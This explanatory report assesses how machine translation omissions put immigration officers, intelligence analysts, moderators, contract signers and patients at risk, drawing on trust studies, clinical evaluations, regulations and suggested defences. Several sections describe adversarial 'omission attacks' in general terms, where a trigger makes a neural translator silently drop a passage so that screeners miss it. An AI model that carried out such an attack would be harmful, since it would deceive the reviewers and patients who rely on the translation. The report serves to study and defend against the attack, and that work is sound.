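The risk depends largely on who wrote the source text. Immigration officers, police investigators and content moderators often read text by people who may want to hide part of it. A hospital writes instructions to help its patients, so any gap in the translation is almost certainly an accident. Someone signing a contract in a foreign language faces a risk between these two, because the other party may be honest but could still gain if an awkward clause goes unread.

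Many of these readers use the same few services. Google announced in spring 2026 that its Translate service handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, as Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, reports. (This is about 33 billion words a day, well below the textbook estimate of hundreds of billions by Jurafsky and Martin.)

### People who screen other people's texts

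ProPublica's 2019 article *Google Says Google Translate Can't Replace Human Translators* describes an internal manual that a refugee assistance group obtained from U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that admits immigrants. The manual called free online translation "the most efficient approach" for officers checking refugees' social media posts in other languages, and named Google, Yahoo and Bing as providers.

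The manual covered only refugees joining a spouse or parent who already had refugee status. In 2017, 1,679 such refugees entered the country. The manual acknowledged that online services sometimes fail on dialect and slang, and let each officer decide whether to ask for an expert translation. But an officer who can't read the post has little basis for that decision, as a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice told ProPublica. Garbled English might prompt the officer to ask for an expert translation, but a clean translation of only half the post would not.

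USCIS would not say in 2019 whether officers still used the manual, so the manual is not evidence of what they do in 2026. The agency did say it would not refuse a refugee because of social media posts alone. This gives some protection to a refugee whose harmless post is mistranslated as a threat, but it does not help officers catch a real threat that the translation leaves out, because they have no reason to look further.

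Mistranslation can also make a harmless message look like a threat. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. They questioned him for several hours before the error was discovered. When a translation omits a threat, there is no arrest to prompt anyone to check the original.

Intelligence agencies have a safeguard against false alarms caused by machine translation. *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2025) describes how American analysts use machine translation to sort large numbers of documents in languages they don't know. The analysts mark each document as relevant or as "Nothing To Report", and human translators translate the relevant ones before anything goes into an intelligence report. This keeps most machine errors out of the reports,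 but a document marked "Nothing To Report" never reaches a translator. An attacker could therefore hide an incriminating sentence by making the machine translation leave it out, as long as the rest of the document looks irrelevant to the analyst.

Defence officials have taken an interest in this kind of attack. C4DT's *MULAN*, a project description from EPFL's digital trust centre, lists armasuisse as the partner in a project on attacking translation models that ran from April 2022 to March 2023. Armasuisse is the Swiss defence procurement office, where one of the NMT-Obfuscator researchers worked. The description gives the 2017 arrest as an example of the harm translation errors can cause. C4DT's *MAXIM* describes a second project with the same partner over the following year, which included adding a word to make a model ignore the next sentence. Neither description mentions a real attack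 or explains how armasuisse uses machine translation.

Accidental omissions have already affected police work. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on a professional interpreter's blog, recounts a traffic stop in Pennsylvania in December 2018. The state trooper and the driver, who spoke only Spanish, passed a phone back and forth, using Google Translate. The app left some of the driver's long answers completely untranslated and turned another into nonsense about a bear and a suitcase. The trooper then searched the luggage and the car, believing that the driver had agreed. A court excluded the evidence, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2021. The trooper could tell that an answer was missing because he had just heard the driver speak, but he would have had no such clue if a long written statement had lost its last sentence.

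These attacks could also harm moderators and parties to contracts, but the attack papers did not test the kinds of text either group reads. One of the hidden passages in the 2024 experiments, "I planted the bomb", resembles something a moderator might look for. Contract clauses are usually much longer than the passages in the experiments, and longer passages were harder to drop.

### Patients and their doctors

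Some doctors use machine translation when writing instructions for patients leaving hospital. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, surveyed 65 physicians working or training in the United States. They found that 17% used Google Translate for this purpose about once a month, and another 14% used it more often.

In a 2019 study, Google Translate got most emergency department instructions right, but 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones carried a risk of significant harm. A 25-sentence instruction sheet in Chinese would have two such sentences on average. These figures cover every kind of error and an older version of the service, so the current rate of harmful omissions is probably much lower.

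A hospital has no reason to put a trigger in its own instructions, but to a patient, a missing warning looks the same whether or not anyone intended it. If the translation of "take this for pain, but do not drive" ends at "pain", the patient may drive home.

Unlike the immigration officer, the hospital's staff can read the source, so they know what the translation should include and can check it before the patient sees it.

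### Do readers notice errors?

Several studies have tested how people react to faulty translations. None reports separate results for omissions, so they are only indirect evidence about missing passages.

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, surveyed Americans about a fictional translation system and kept 89 responses. Everyone read five news translations and rated their trust in the system before and after seeing a human translation of each text. The first three translations and the last were good. The fourth was also good for one group, but it was in clumsy English for another and in smooth English with the wrong meaning for the third.

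Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation. It fell by only 0.21 after the misleading one, which was not significantly different from the group that saw a good translation. Even seeing the human version didn't noticeably reduce people's trust in the misleading translation.

The study was a small pilot with a single example of each kind of error. At the start, 57% of the group that read the misleading text viewed machine translation positively, compared with 31% of the group that read the clumsy one. The researchers also didn't check whether people realized from the human version that the machine translation had misled them. The difference in trust is still large enough to take seriously, and a translation with an omission would normally read smoothly, like the misleading text.

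A follow-up paper, *Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021), found that fluency and believability are closely related but not the same, perhaps because meaning also affects believability. A translation that accurately covers half of an ordinary news report is both fluent and plausible.

In the largest of these studies, *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors at a language museum in Washington, D.C., to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. The visitors read four short messages about where she had been, each in Spanish with an English translation, and chose which of two pictures showed the place. The second and third translations had errors. In one, the Spanish for "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" was translated as "Write letters and signs of many languages". The correct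 picture for that message showed writing on a floor, and the other showed sticky notes on a wall.

The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish did not rate the faulty translations as significantly worse than the correct ones, even when the English was visibly odd. Only about 20 of them saw each type of error, so a small effect could have been missed. The 353 who knew some Spanish noticed odd English but not wrong meanings. Both groups chose the wrong picture more often when the error pointed to it, and the type of error had no significant effect on how confident people felt.

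Xiao and colleagues conclude that people often rely on a translation they aren't sure is right because they don't know how to check it. After each choice, the visitors learned whether they had picked the right picture. Those misled by translation errors were more likely to start comparing the Spanish with the English, but the comparison didn't help people who couldn't read Spanish well. A victim of an omission attack usually gets no feedback, and so has even less reason to start checking.

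Professional translators describe a similar trend. One medical translator told the BBC that she had seen a machine turn the symbol for "micro" into "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too large. According to Colliander, she said such errors are much harder to spot now that the surrounding text sounds natural.

### Does extra information help?

In the study by Mehandru and colleagues, physicians who knew no Chinese read 28 sentences from real hospital instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They decided first without help and then again with one of two aids. Thirty saw a label from quality estimation software, and 35 saw a back-translation into English.

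The table gives the share of physicians who made the right decision for five translations that carried a clinical risk.

| English sentence | Risk from the translation | With back-translation | With quality label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Take two antibiotics at the stated doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Resume epilepsy medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
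| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The quality labels were often wrong about dangerous translations. Of the nine translations that carried a moderate or greater risk, seven were labeled as keeping all or most of the original meaning. A physician who trusted the labels would have handed over those seven translations.

But back-translation did not clearly improve the physicians' decisions overall. The researchers scored each decision by whether it was right and how confident the physician was, with 100 as a perfect score. Quality labels raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translations raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6, which could be chance. Physicians with back-translations did worse on the good translations, so some of their success with the bad ones may have come from rejecting more translations. Rejecting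 more can be reasonable for a hospital, since a needless review takes some time and a missing warning could do much more harm.

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compared four aids in a similar experiment with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each person judged whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 information were safe to give to a neighbour, first without help and then with one of the aids. Half of the translations were unsafe. One aid showed AskQE's questions with both sets of answers. The last column of the table comes from adding up the decisions listed in the paper's appendix.

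| Aid | Right before help | Right with help | Right with help, unsafe translations only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighted errors | 59.3% | 64.7% | 53.9% |
| Written explanation by a language model | 63.4% | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.2% |
| Questions with two sets of answers | 65.9% | 76.5% | 69.1% |

Before getting any help, people rejected only 51% of the unsafe translations, about what guessing would achieve. Even with the questions and answers, they accepted almost a third of the unsafe translations.

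Two of the ten unsafe translations had omissions. Results for those two alone would come closest to testing whether people notice missing content, but the paper doesn't report them. They would also be rather uncertain, since about 18 people used each aid.

Highlighting was the least effective aid. It marked words in the Spanish text, so it couldn't mark a passage that was missing from it. If the software found nothing wrong, the screen displayed the message that the AI "did not detect any errors", which could make a reader more confident in an incomplete translation.

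The people in both experiments, like the hospital staff, could read the source text, which the usual victim of an omission attack cannot do. Ki and colleagues note that for someone who reads only the translated language, a back-translation would not be suitable and the questions would need to be redesigned. If software wrote the new questions from the shortened translation, none would mention the missing passage.

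One study, by Martindale and Carpuat (2025), tested likely victims, 26 analysts at an American intelligence agency who regularly sort texts with machine translation. The analysts read Persian comments from Iranian news sites and marked those that expressed opinions about the war in Ukraine or about Hezbollah and ISIS. Twelve analysts saw output from one neural system, and 14 from two. For half of the tasks, everyone also saw a translation from Motrans, an older system built from dictionaries and rules.

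A second neural translation more than doubled the odds of a correct decision about relevance. An analyst who is right 75% of the time with one neural translation would be right about 87% of the time with two. Adding Motrans instead would raise the figure to about 82%. Adding both would raise it to about 84%, so a third translation did not improve on two neural ones.

The study probably overstates the everyday benefit, because the researchers deliberately included comments that the first system translated badly and the second translated well. The extra translations also didn't significantly improve judgments about whether a comment was for or against its subject. But finding an omitted passage is more like judging relevance than judging stance, since the reader only needs to see that one translation mentions something the other lacks.

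Another reason Motrans might be useful against omission attacks is that each word or phrase in its output comes from particular words in the source, and it doesn't rely on a predicted end token to stop. A trigger built for a neural model would have no obvious way to cut the translation short. Nobody has tested this, and the reader would have to put up with clumsy English.

### How serious is the threat?

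Sadrizadeh and colleagues argue that hiding part of a text can be more dangerous than lowering the quality of a translation or changing specific words. The source text can look innocent, and the attacker can deny any intent.

The 2018 trust survey supports half of this comparison. People trusted a system less after a clumsy translation, so an attack that makes the output worse also gives the reader a reason for suspicion. But an attack that changes a word can leave the translation just as smooth as an omission does. In Wallace and colleagues' test, Google changed a dangerously high body temperature to room temperature, and a German reader would have had no obvious reason to suspect the number. No study has compared the harm from the two kinds of attack, which would depend mostly on the text.

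Someone who wants to reach many people without arranging anything first could put a trigger in a public post. Everyone who knows the language can read the whole post, while a moderator who relies on translation sees only the harmless part. Two criminals who want to hide private messages from a moderator have much less reason to use the attack, because they can more easily use an encrypted app or agree on a code word, neither of which depends on a translation model.

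Encryption also doesn't help someone who wants to mislead the reader of the translation. That attacker could lie in the source text, which would be easier than finding a trigger. Causing an omission makes sense only when the passage has to be in the original. A seller might need a contract to include a penalty clause in order to enforce it later, or a company might have to publish a warning that it would prefer foreign customers not to read. These cases are plausible but fairly narrow, and the attack would fail if a lawyer read the original.

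The attacker also has to know which translation system the reader will use, but this may not be difficult. The USCIS manual, which became public, named three providers, and guessing Google Translate will often be right. Attackers can test their text on each free service beforehand to see whether the passage disappears. They can't be sure that the reader's version behaves the same way, particularly since Google Translate has had two modes that use different models.

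Finally, anyone who reads the source can see the passage missing from the translation. This can deter attacks in public posts, because speakers of the language may report them. It gives little protection where people who can read the source see a text only after somebody has flagged its translation. The officer with the manual and the analyst sorting documents both work this way, and the attack is designed to keep the text from being flagged.

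The claim that omission is the more dangerous attack seems right for screening, where reviewers stop checking a text once its translation looks harmless. It is much less convincing for readers who will discuss the text with the sender, ask a colleague or eventually see the original. For most people, who use translation for things like recipes and hotel reviews, an accidental omission is far more likely than a deliberate one.

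The two attack papers describe only the researchers' own tests. A lack of known victims would be weak evidence of safety, because someone who found a sentence missing would probably assume the machine had made a mistake. Without the exact source text and the same version of the service, they could not easily show that it was an attack.

### What the rules require

American health-care rules include a specific requirement for machine translation. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, forbids discrimination in health programmes, including against people with limited English. It applies to organisations that receive federal money, health programmes run by the federal government, and the insurance marketplaces the law created (National Health Law Program, 2025).

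The government finalised detailed regulations under this section in 2024. According to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a qualified human translator must review an organisation's machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source uses complex, non-literal or technical language. Instructions about medicines would normally meet at least one of these conditions.

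A translator who reviews a machine translation should catch an omission if they compare the translation with the original, but would miss it if they checked only whether the Spanish or Chinese reads well.

The regulations have so far stayed in place through a change of administration. HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the health department to health organisations, explained the language provisions in December 2024. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) still included them in July 2026. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, a legal commentary, calls the federal framework ambiguous and warns that states add their own rules on disclosure and review. But it finds that these rules share the principle that AI may assist a qualified human translator but can't replace one where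 patients need meaningful access.

Outside health care, federal policy has moved towards fewer language services and more automation. In March 2025, President Trump declared English the official language of the United States and revoked an order from 2000 on services for people with limited English. In guidance that July, the Justice Department told agencies to reduce non-essential services in other languages and encouraged responsible use of AI and machine translation. The guidance did not end the duty of human review in health care, because guidance can't repeal the Section 1557 regulations.

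These rules protect people who receive information from an institution. The Section 1557 regulations don't cover an immigration officer who translates a refugee's post or a company that translates a supplier's contract.

### What readers and organisations can do

A reader who has the source text can translate its last sentence or two separately. With no trigger in front of it, the system should translate "the revolution begins at 6pm" normally. This follows from how the attacks work, although neither attack paper tested it as a defence. The check takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the source language. For an important text, the reader can translate the whole thing in short pieces and compare the result with the full translation.

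Pasting the text into a second, unrelated service is also worthwhile. The analysts in the 2025 study made better decisions with two neural translations, and most liked having both. Software that shows both translations side by side would make this easier for people who screen texts all day. For long documents, the software would also need to line up the matching passages, because readers may not compare two long blocks of text closely.

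Organisations that screen texts should send a random sample of the harmless-looking ones to a human translator. If human translators see only the texts that seem relevant, they will miss those that look harmless because the machine translation left something out. Suppose a sender hides messages in ten documents and the organisation checks a random 5% of its harmless-looking documents. It has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and could then recheck everything else from that sender. Random checks would also show how often the system leaves things out by accident.

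Hospitals and others who write the source text can use a back-translation or a set of questions to check for missing information, since both helped people in the experiments. They should still do the human review when a translation gets a good quality score, because many dangerous translations got a reassuring label in the physicians' study. For messages they reuse, they can pay for a professional translation once, though the Pennsylvania trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car and still used Google Translate.

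Before refusing an application, signing a contract or closing an investigation, the person responsible should have someone who knows both languages compare the complete original with the complete translation. Even three machine translations did not reliably improve the analysts' understanding of what a writer thought, which also supports this check.

Anyone who finds a gap should save the translation, the date, the service and mode they used, and an exact copy of the source text, because a trigger may depend on a single word or an odd character. If the same word comes before the missing passage in several texts from one sender, the gap is less likely to be an accident.
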